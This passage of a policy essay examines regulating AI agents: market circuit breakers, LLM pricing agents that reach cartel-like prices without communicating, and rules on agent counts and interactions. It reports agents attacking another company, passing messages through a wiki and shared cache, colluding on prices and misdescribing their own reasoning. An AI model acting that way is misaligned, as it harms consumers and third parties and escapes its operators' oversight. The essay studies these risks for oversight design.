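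In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5%, and closing the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later, it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the market closed for the day.

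In the United States, where the first two thresholds are falls of 7% and 13%, market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, and the market never fell far enough to reach the second threshold. An industry working group found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the system, so it was partly judging its own work, but the contrast with China suggests that the settings matter a great deal.

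Order limits have a similar record. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found that the number of shares on offer at the best prices collapsed after the Italian exchange began to charge for high ratios of orders to trades. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found that a similar fee in Oslo reduced the ratios with little effect on the cost of trading. The Oslo exchange exempted some orders that helped other traders, such as those that improved the best price. Together, the studies show that a crude limit can drive away traders who would cushion a crash, but neither shows that a limit prevented one.

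Sudden crashes have also continued. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Some investment funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because the pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

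In October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes. The CME paused its futures on the pound, but most currency trading takes place elsewhere, through banks and many separate platforms. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the pause may have made matters worse, because some firms relied on the futures price and stopped offering to trade when it disappeared.

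Checks on orders can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's system blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe. The system had shown the trader a long list of warnings, which he could dismiss without reading them all.

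The rules seem to limit the damage from one firm's mistake, and a pause in trading can stop a chain of sales within one market. The rules work worst when trading can continue in other markets. They have not stopped sudden crashes, but these cases don't prove that the rules failed, since there might have been more crashes without them.

### What financial regulators say about AI agents

AI agents that place orders on an EU exchange already fall under these rules because the rules cover any program that decides on orders automatically. Regulators have become more worried that this may not be enough. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude,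 amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His committee had examined what might happen when several agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

In an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected Parliament's charge of a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described plans to test for *herding*, in which agents all buy or sell at once. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations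 to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Breeden asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to pauses or kill switches, that could limit trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also considered building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, so that an agent might, for example, sell more slowly when prices are already falling fast. But a firm whose agent did this would lose money to rivals whose agents did not, so such a rule would have to bind every large trader.

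So far, these are warnings about the future. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Other regulators have focused on different dangers. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reported that international, American and Canadian bodies had cited high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity.

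### What carries over to other agents

An exchange knows its members and can cut any of them off. All trades in its market pass through its computers, so it can intervene in one place. Prices are also visible to everyone, so software can immediately detect signs of trouble, such as a 10% fall in five minutes.

A company that runs its own fleet of agents has the first two advantages, and a marketplace for agents can have them too if it checks who joins. The open web has neither. If one site blocks a group of agents, they can move to another, as orders for Accenture did. OpenAI's agents used both a public wiki and a shared software cache to exchange messages, so closing one channel might not have stopped them from communicating.

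The lack of a price may be harder to overcome. No price or similar measure moved when the bank refused the baker's loan, and no index would show that a thousand fake personas had made a fringe opinion look popular. The exchange rules fit better where agents do deal in prices. If thousands of household agents leave one energy retailer at once, the retailers can see it happening, and a regulator could slow switching until prices settle.

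Exchanges can also undo much of the damage by cancelling trades. They cancelled nearly 21,000 after the Flash Crash, according to PLANSPONSOR. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not make its stolen data secret again. When harm can't be reversed, limits that apply before an agent acts matter more than a pause afterwards.

The trading thresholds would be useless for regulating most AI agents. Even if the agents on OpenAI's message board sent all of their roughly 70,000 messages during the six days of the attack, the whole group would have averaged one message every seven seconds. That is far below the two per second that the EU allows one trading firm in one instrument. A rule on agents' interactions would need limits based on what agents can do with each message.

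A pause for AI agents would also need a different design. The five-second pause in 2010 was enough because other traders could place new orders in that time. A language model may need longer than that for a single step, and if all the agents run on the same model and nothing else changes, they may resume what they were doing when the pause ends. Someone would have to use the pause to remove the faulty instruction or close the channel between the agents.

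The duties that trading rules place on individual firms are the easiest to apply to AI agents. A company can introduce agents gradually, limit what each may spend or access, keep a way to stop them all, and record which agent took each action. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. EU trading firms must be able to trace every order to the program that sent it, and a similar duty for AI agents could have helped OpenAI identify them sooner.

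## When do pricing agents break competition law?

Companies break competition law when they agree on prices, whether in a meeting or through a shared pricing tool. But agents that only react to each other's prices usually break no law, even if their prices end up as high as a cartel's. Researchers have studied this form of tacit coordination more closely than any other.

### Why high prices can be stable

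Suppose two shops sell similar kettles, which cost them $20 apiece. If both charge $25, each sells 60 a week and makes a profit of $300. This is the competitive price, because neither shop could earn more by changing only its own price. If both charge $30, each sells 50 and makes $500. One shop could then make $602 by cutting its price to $27, which would win customers from the other and raise its sales to 86.

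The cut gains the shop $102 in the first week. But if the other shop responds by returning to $25 for good, the best the first shop can do is follow. It then earns $300 a week instead of $500. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to the shop today. Both shops will keep charging $30 if, for each of them,

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

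In this example, a shop loses by cutting its price if it values next week's dollar at more than about 34 cents today, since (602 − 500) / (602 − 300) is about 0.34. At an interest rate of 10% a year, next week's dollar is worth 99.8 cents today, so few real businesses would be impatient enough to gain from a price cut.

The shop might also hope that its rival won't notice the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the chance of detection to the condition. If the rival has a one-in-ten chance of spotting the cut each week, the required discount factor rises from 0.34 to 0.84. Hiding prices therefore makes coordination harder, though a patient shop would still meet the condition.

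When the condition holds, high prices can last, but two sellers who have never communicated won't necessarily reach them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the whole theory of repeated games, which allows both competitive and near-monopoly prices. Researchers therefore have to run the agents to find out which prices they reach.

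### Learning programs and petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimated profits for each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table after each result.

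The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Their profits still ended up roughly 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to what a single owner of both sellers would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. This closely resembles the threat that keeps the kettle shops at $30, except that the punishment was temporary.

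The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. In their 2020 working paper, they found that where two stations competed, profit margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

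If the software had been better at judging what drivers would pay, a lone adopter should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with programs slowly learning to coordinate. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether the stations' programs had learned to coordinate on their own or a supplier had designed them to keep prices high.

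### Agents built on language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into nearly the same simulated market. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The product cost $1 to supply, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

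The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In both, they told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Agents charged $1.69 on average when the prompt added that lower prices typically increase sales. When it instead added that they should not "take actions which undermine profitability", they charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits.

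The agents often wrote notes warning against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning of this kind and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the warnings raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting the rival lowered them by about the same amount. By this measure, the warnings about price wars explain a modest part of the high prices.

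Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues retested the prompt that had produced higher prices, this time with GPT-5.2, and the agents charged $1.79 on average. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found that all three proprietary ones kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so less reliably. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with one of the original prompts, but only 29% did with the other.

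### Would this happen in a real market?

One objection to the early experiments was that the programs learned too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or over 2,300 years at one price a day. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. The agents that Keppo and colleagues built on a version of DeepSeek-R1 settled on high prices after an average of 195 rounds.

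These agents learn fast, but competitors can still undercut them. In one test by Bichler and colleagues, a conventional program that took its rival's prices into account stayed just below a language-model agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped charging the high price, and prices fell. A seller might therefore hesitate to use an agent that keeps its prices high while others undercut it.

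A second objection is that most experiments use pairs of identical sellers, while real sellers differ from one another. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers one feature at a time and compared average prices with the competitive price.

| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 agents | GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to value future profit | 22% above | 57% above |
| Only one told to value future profit | 10% above | 36% above |
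| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 7% above | 42% above |
| Both told to value only current profit | About equal | 29% below |

They conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. This holds for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-5-mini agents still overcharged by 36–42% when sellers differed, so such differences may give less protection as models improve, though there were only five GPT-5-mini runs per condition. Pairing a DeepSeek-R1 agent with an older kind of learning program reduced the markup to 2–8%, but the markup was still 21% when the agent was paired with a smaller language model.

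Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 36% too high with three DeepSeek-R1 agents but only 3% too high with five. They measure both against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five in this market. The three agents charged $2.00, which is the monopoly price and 46% above the competitive price for three sellers. The five agents never settled on a common price, but even the lowest price averaged $1.51, about 15% above the competitive price for five.

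The third objection is that results depend on how someone sets up the agent, and they do. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. Bichler and colleagues found that the information an agent receives also affects its prices. Agents that saw a full record of their rival's prices could keep prices high even when the cheaper seller took every customer, while those that saw only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price.

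This sensitivity is a reason not to treat any single markup as a forecast. But the prompts that raised prices were ordinary business instructions, so the sensitivity doesn't show that the problem is unlikely. A seller could easily lower its prices by changing the prompt, but it has little reason to.

### Agreement and reaction

US law forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law forbids agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation that still involves some contact. Neither law stops a company from looking at a rival's price and deciding on its own to match it. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

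This is reasonable because a court can order two shops to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order one to ignore the other's displayed prices. Lawyers who suspect a cartel therefore look for further evidence, such as emails or exchanges of private data. The agents in these pricing experiments would leave no such evidence, because they never communicated and their owners had asked only for profit.

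A company also can't rely on asking its agent whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning is about how well a company supervises its software, and it doesn't make parallel pricing an agreement.

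The law is easier to apply if agents negotiate prices in messages. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which agents colluded by communicating through means other than prices. Such messages would resemble a cartel's emails, but a court would still have to decide whether the agents' owners were responsible.

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in *VM Remonts* (2016), where an outside contractor had coordinated several companies' bids. It held that a company is liable if it controlled the contractor, knowingly contributed to the scheme, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A company that gives an agent both pricing power and a way to message rivals would now find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

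### When competitors share a pricing tool

Prosecutors have a stronger case when competing companies give private data to the same software. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train only on private data that is at least 12 months old. The company must also redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and accept an outside monitor. A federal court has to approve such settlements, so the department published the proposed judgment in early 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether the software itself was illegal.

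California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. Companies may not use such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coerce others into adopting its prices. The act also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently.

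New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It is stricter because a landlord can break it by following the recommendations of software that combines several landlords' data, even without a separate agreement. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that its software's recommendations are protected speech.

The two kettle shops would probably escape both laws. If each runs its own agent, they share no tool. If both subscribe to one service that tracks competitors' prices, California's definition could cover the service, but a prosecutor would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

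France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has studied the market for agents more broadly. Its advisory *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, published in English in September, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. This concentration matters for pricing because competing sellers may well use the same model, even if they never share data. Agents that shop on a customer's behalf were not yet available in France.

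### Three ways to close the gap

Banning shared data or tools is the simplest remedy, and a regulator can check compliance without understanding the algorithm. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices was among the changes that lowered prices most, which gives this remedy some support. But a ban works best where the data is private, such as the rents landlords have actually agreed with tenants. Online shops have to show their prices to customers, so rivals' agents can read them too.

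Regulators could instead audit the algorithm. Reading a language model's prompt would reveal little, because the prompts in these experiments were so innocent, and the model's written reasoning is unreliable too. Lee and Park compared what agents wrote had influenced their prices with the patterns in the prices themselves. With three sellers, GPT-5's account matched its behaviour best of the nine models, but its prices were too high. The most collusive model stated its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed what its prices responded to.

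An auditor would learn more by running the agent in a simulated market with the same data, memory and update schedule it has in real use. The result would still depend on which rivals the auditor chose, because an agent that competes against one kind of program may coordinate with another.

The third remedy tests the algorithm's prices without examining how it works. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit that a seller's algorithm passes if it responds well to market conditions. The audit measures *regret*, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging a different price, given what its rivals actually charged. If a kettle shop earned $500 a week at $30 when it could have earned $602 at $27, its regret is $102 a week. At $25, its regret is zero. A shop that repeatedly passes up a profitable price cut is probably trying to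 avoid its rival's response, and the audit detects this without evidence of communication.

However, the regulator has to know the seller's costs. If the shop's kettles cost it just under $26 instead of $20, charging $30 would be its most profitable response to a rival at $30, and its regret would be zero. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports experiments in which a regulator who knew very little about costs could miss prices above the competitive level. The paper also makes the audit easier to use by dropping the original requirement that algorithms give every possible price some chance of being chosen. That requirement would force sellers to charge prices they knew to be bad.

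Failing the test would not prove a crime under present law, because a shop may decide on its own not to cut its prices. Legislators would have to attach a legal consequence to failing, such as requiring the seller to justify its prices or change its algorithm. They would also have to explain why the rule applied only to software, since a human shopkeeper who avoided price wars would fail the same test.

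### Borrowing from cartel enforcement

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) ask in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* whether the measures authorities use against human cartels would work on agents. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not test any of the measures.

| Measure | Use against human cartels | Version for agents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Penalties in training, loss of tools, exclusion from a marketplace | A developer can relaunch a banned agent with a small change |
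| Leniency | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report the others | An agent may have no knowledge of colluding, or may file false reports |
| Monitoring | Authorities screen bids and prices for odd patterns | Logs of messages, prices and tool use, with random audits | Similar agents produce similar prices without coordinating |
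| Market design | Sealed bids stop cartel members from spotting a cheat in time | Delayed or combined price data, a mix of models | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
| Governance | Bidders certify that they set their bids independently | Documentation, outside oversight, gradual release | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

Sanctions transfer better if they fall on the company instead of the agent, since a company can't escape a fine by renaming its software. Garra tested something close to this by deducting from agents' profits a penalty that grew as they kept overcharging. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only their lower profits. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, the average price had been 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The penalty lowered this to 8%, and a warning in the prompt that the market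 was monitored lowered it to 24%. Each was tested in only seven runs, and the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

Of the tools used against human cartels, leniency for members who confess works least well on pricing agents. It works on human cartels because each member knows a secret that could convict the others, but agents that only watch each other's prices have no secret to reveal. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal to reward a price cut instead of a confession. A regulator promises the first seller to cut its price that it will top up that seller's income if the others retaliate. This removes the threat of retaliation that keeps prices high. If every seller believes the promise, prices should fall without the regulator paying anything, but agents could also learn to take turns colluding and collecting the reward.

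A regulator that changes the market doesn't have to prove what any agent did. When Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level, the two agents' prices fell below the new competitive level in every run. Three French mobile operators had similarly avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. They responded with low-cost brands. But part of the price drop in Garra's test came from ordinary competition with another seller, and regulators can't always find a company willing to enter a market.

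## How would a rule on the number of agents or their interactions work?

Competition law covers prices, but lawmakers could also write a general rule for anyone who runs many agents or links them together. For example, they could require every operator with 100 or more agents to register. They would have to decide what counts as an agent, whose agents to add together, why the threshold should be 100, and what an operator must do on reaching it.

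### What to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to illustrate how hard it is to count agents. Someone asks an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model, while a cluster of cheaper agents surveys nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, the cheaper agents no longer exist. The Claude agents could count as one, since they began as identical copies, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

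A law could settle this by counting every copy, but users often don't know how many copies they have. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task. With a limit of 100, someone who typed a single request could break the law without knowing it. The law would also have to say whether it limits the number of agents running at the same moment or their total running time. A limit of 100 agents at once would forbid running a thousand agents for five minutes, which is about 83 hours in total, but allow running 99 agents all day, which is 2,376 hours.

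Lawmakers could count something other than agents, but operators can get around each of the alternatives too.

| What the rule counts | Who can measure it | How an operator could stay under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | The operator | Give several agents' work to one agent |
| Accounts | The platform | Let many agents share an account |
| Actions per hour | The service the agents use | Spread the actions over more hours or more services |
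| Computing power | The model provider or infrastructure host | Use smaller models or several suppliers |
| Permissions | The operator and whoever grants access | Divide permissions among agents that pass work to each other |

A rule could count agents, accounts or actions, and the better choice depends on the harm. A limit on agents would miss a single program that runs a thousand accounts. A limit on accounts has a similar gap, because many programs can share one. A rule against false consensus on a social network should count accounts, because those are what readers see. A rule against overloading a service should count actions, as the EU does when it tests whether a trading firm sends two messages a second.

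Cloud companies already meter computing power, but the amount used is a poor guide to harm. A coding agent can produce a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on one long job. The same number of tokens would make roughly 14,000 short social media posts of about 70 tokens each.

Permissions are closer to what regulators care about, because they determine what an agent can do. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, describes options for restricting what agents can do in the financial system, so that rogue agents can't easily acquire large amounts of money. The options draw on an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. But permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent that can read a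 database and send email has everything it needs to leak data. An agent may also need both permissions to prepare and send an ordinary report.

### Whose agents, how many, and what follows

Song and colleagues want social media platforms to set "clear limits on the number of bots each entity can have". They don't say what the number should be or whether an entity is a person, a company or a group of companies. They also want platforms to monitor how several bots reinforce the same message, so their proposal combines a limit on the number of bots with a rule on their interactions.

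The same paper suggests good uses for groups of agents, such as an app that helps teenagers avoid smoking. The app could introduce several agents that all support this goal, because a united group may persuade better than a single agent. A cap low enough to stop a group from pressuring voters would also block this use. A platform could allow exceptions, but then it would have to judge each operator's purpose.

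A rule could limit how many agents one person runs, as US law does for drones. eCFR's *Part 107* (2016) forbids one person to fly more than one small drone at a time. The pilot or an observer must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, so the limit reflects how much one person can watch. Companies can fly several drones per pilot if they get a waiver, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. A similar limit on agents would defeat the purpose of most agent fleets, which companies use so that nobody has to watch each agent.

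The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different approach in its proposed 2025 rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that a delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones with a permit, and a surveying company up to 25. Above those numbers, the company would need a certificate, which would require a safety management system, an approved training programme, validation tests and closer oversight. A company with a single drone would also need the certificate if the drone was too heavy or flew over a densely populated area. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

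This would be a better model for AI agents than the one-drone limit. It sets different numbers for different activities, treats size as one sign of risk among several, and puts the duties on the company instead of the pilot. A company that outgrows its permit can continue once it meets stricter conditions. But the FAA has an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because drones are physical objects that can't copy themselves.

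Lawmakers have to choose a limit more carefully when the consequences of crossing it are more severe. If crossing the limit only meant a ten-minute registration, it would matter little that most of the registered fleets were harmless. A ban at the same number would stop the harmless fleets too, so it would need much stronger evidence that fleets of that size are dangerous.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, a September 2026 announcement, describes what the duties might be. The memo came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. It recommends agent identifiers and model registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reports, and incentives such as insurance. The memo's title includes the word "thresholds", but the announcement gives no number of agents at which these duties should start.

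Research doesn't supply an obvious number either. Song and colleagues found that persuasion did not rise steadily with group size, and Ashery and colleagues found that the tipping points in their populations depended on the model. Any single threshold in a statute would therefore be partly arbitrary, and it could become outdated as one agent becomes able to do work that used to take ten.

### Splitting a fleet

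Suppose that operators must register once they run 100 agents. Someone who sets up 11 shell companies with 99 agents each can run 1,089 agents without registering any of them. In general, with a limit of T, an operator who wants N unregistered agents needs

N / (T − 1)

companies, rounded up to a whole number. If each company costs $500 a year to maintain, the operator avoids registration for $5,500. Lowering the limit to 10 would raise the cost to $60,500, because the operator would need 121 companies. It would also force every small firm with ten agents to register, and a well-funded influence campaign could still afford to evade the rule.

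A better fix is to add together all the agents under common control, which brings the total back to 1,089. US regulators do something similar when they limit how many commodity futures contracts one trader may hold. They generally add together all the accounts that a trader controls, or in which the trader owns at least 10%. They also combine the accounts of traders who act under an agreement, even an unwritten one. This last test would help if a campaign asked 1,000 volunteers to run one agent each with the same script, because the campaign might not own or control any of the agents.

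A definition of control also has to be narrow. A model provider can stop all its customers' agents by cutting off access to its models. If that alone counted as control, OpenAI would be the operator of millions of agents it knows nothing about. A more sensible test is whether someone can both instruct the agents and stop them.

To count agents together, a regulator also has to know who controls them, but 11 shell companies may look unrelated on paper. Arbel and colleagues compare tying each agent's actions to a person with the identity checks banks run on customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls a link between an agent and a legal person *identity binding*. But if the legal person is a shell company, the regulator still has to find its owner. That became harder in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from having to report their real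 owners to the government.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that AI agents would run but identifiable people would own. The law would recognize an action on the company's behalf only if it had a digital certificate. Without one, an A-corp could not borrow money or sign a contract, so its operator would have a strong reason to comply. One person could still own 11 A-corps, but a regulator could see this and count their agents together. The threat of invalid contracts would deter influence campaigns less, because a fake persona can post on social media without signing anything.

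Ticket sellers have faced the same problem with accounts. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids getting around the technical controls that sellers use to enforce their purchase limits, and knowingly reselling tickets obtained that way. It does not limit how many bots anyone can run. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a ticket broker of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. The average was 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit.

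This law has two features that are useful for a rule on agents. The law relies on a limit on tickets, which are scarce and easy to count, and it makes evading that limit an offence in itself. But the FTC has to discover who is behind the accounts. It brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. The three brokers agreed to penalties of over $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

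### When the number is the wrong measure

A large group of agents can be harmless. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 of its agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. A rule that applied at 100 agents would have covered this search simply because so many agents ran at once. A search for dangerous DNA sequences would be a concern, but it could fall outside the rule if it used fewer agents and took longer.

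Even two agents can cause serious harm. A bank must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, separate from its traders. Kaptein and colleagues describe an advisory agent that reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Their exchange can break the barrier between the two departments even though each agent stays within its own permissions. The pair of models that Jones and colleagues used to write vulnerable code would also fall far below any likely threshold.

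Defenders of a numerical limit could reply that all simple limits have exceptions. Some people can drive safely above the speed limit, but the limit is still useful because speed makes most crashes worse. This argument works for agents if larger fleets do more harm on average. That is plausible for fake accounts, since each one adds to a false impression of public support. The argument is weaker for agents in general, because we can infer little from a fleet's size about what its members can do or whether they affect each other.

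A count of agents also ignores how they interact. It would give 950 agents that never exchange a message the same score as 950 that plan an attack together. Reid and colleagues instead want governance to target the whole system of interacting agents.

### Limits on agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating how independently an agent acts instead of the number of agents. It divides agency into three properties. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently an agent keeps its preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking a person. *Goal persistence* is how long it keeps pursuing a goal after setbacks.

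They propose to measure these with *probes*, simple statistical models that read a property from the numbers inside a language model as it runs. To control persistence, for example, developers would put a model through tasks with many steps and find a direction, v, in its internal state, h, that corresponds to persisting. They could then adjust the model's persistence by replacing h with

h + αv

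where α determines the size of the change. A second probe would measure the result, and software would adjust α until the score reached a target between −1 and 1.

With such a scale, regulators could test agents before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and ban agents above a certain score. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. But nobody yet knows whether the scale would work. Other researchers have used the method to change a chatbot's assumptions about a user's age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that it would also work for agency, but report no experiments of their own.

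A limit on persistence might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents looked for ways around problems that may have had no solution. But customers often want an agent that keeps trying, so reducing persistence would make the product less valuable. The limit would also apply to each agent separately, so if each one gave up after an hour but left notes for the next, the group could pursue a goal for weeks.

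These probes require access to a model's internals, which a model provider has but a marketplace that receives another company's agent does not. The marketplace would have to trust the provider's score, and anyone running an openly available model could change its settings after it was scored.

### Rules on interactions

An interaction-based rule would apply when agents can affect one another or jointly affect someone else. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes controls for companies' agents, expresses the reasoning in a formula. The risk from a group is the sum of each agent's own risk, Rᵢ, plus a term, φ, for each pair's interaction:

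group risk = ΣRᵢ + Σφ(i, j) + effects that involve three or more agents

If agents have no effect on one another, every φ is zero and the group's risk is no greater than the sum of its members' risks. The formula is hard to apply directly because a regulator would have to estimate φ for every pair of agents.

The links between agents also determine how far an error can travel. Suppose that each agent with an error passes it to s others on average. If s is below 1, one error eventually affects an average of

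1 / (1 − s)

agents. That comes to 2 agents when s is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. If s is above 1, the error can spread through much of the fleet, however large it is. *The CASE Framework* recommends dividing a fleet into isolated cells, so that an error cannot spread beyond one cell. A company with 10,000 agents in cells of 20 would then have at most 20 affected agents from one error. A limit on the size of a connected group would therefore make more sense than a limit on the whole fleet.

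A rule could look for several kinds of interaction:

- **Shared targets.** The rule would apply when one operator's agents act on the same person, server or auction. This would cover a group of agents that argues with one voter, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. An operator can find shared targets cheaply in its own logs. The target itself may not be able to tell a coordinated group from thousands of unrelated agents that are all checking the same airline's prices.
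- **Shared memory.** The rule would apply when one agent can read what another writes. Abrahamsson and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed how much a shared store can matter. *The CASE Framework* recommends labelling each entry with its source, giving it an expiry date and restricting who can write. But agents can also use stores that nobody meant them to share, as OpenAI's agents did with a software cache.
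- **Action across organisations.** The rule would apply when agents act on systems that belong to others, where their operator can't easily undo mistakes. An operator can usually see when this happens. On its own, however, this trigger would cover almost every agent that uses the web.

A record of agents' interactions is easier to store than to understand. The 70,000 messages from the July incident would fit easily on a phone, but a person who spent 30 seconds reading each one would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. A record of who wrote each message also doesn't show who read it. If all 1,200 agents on the board read every message, there could have been 84 million readings. Regulators and operators would need software to search such records, and would have to accept some errors.

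Kaptein and colleagues propose a program outside the agent that would check each proposed action before it happens. The program would compare the action with what the agents had already done and estimate the chance that it would break a rule. For example, it might allow an email after an agent had read a public web page, but block the same email after the agent had read a confidential file. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results.

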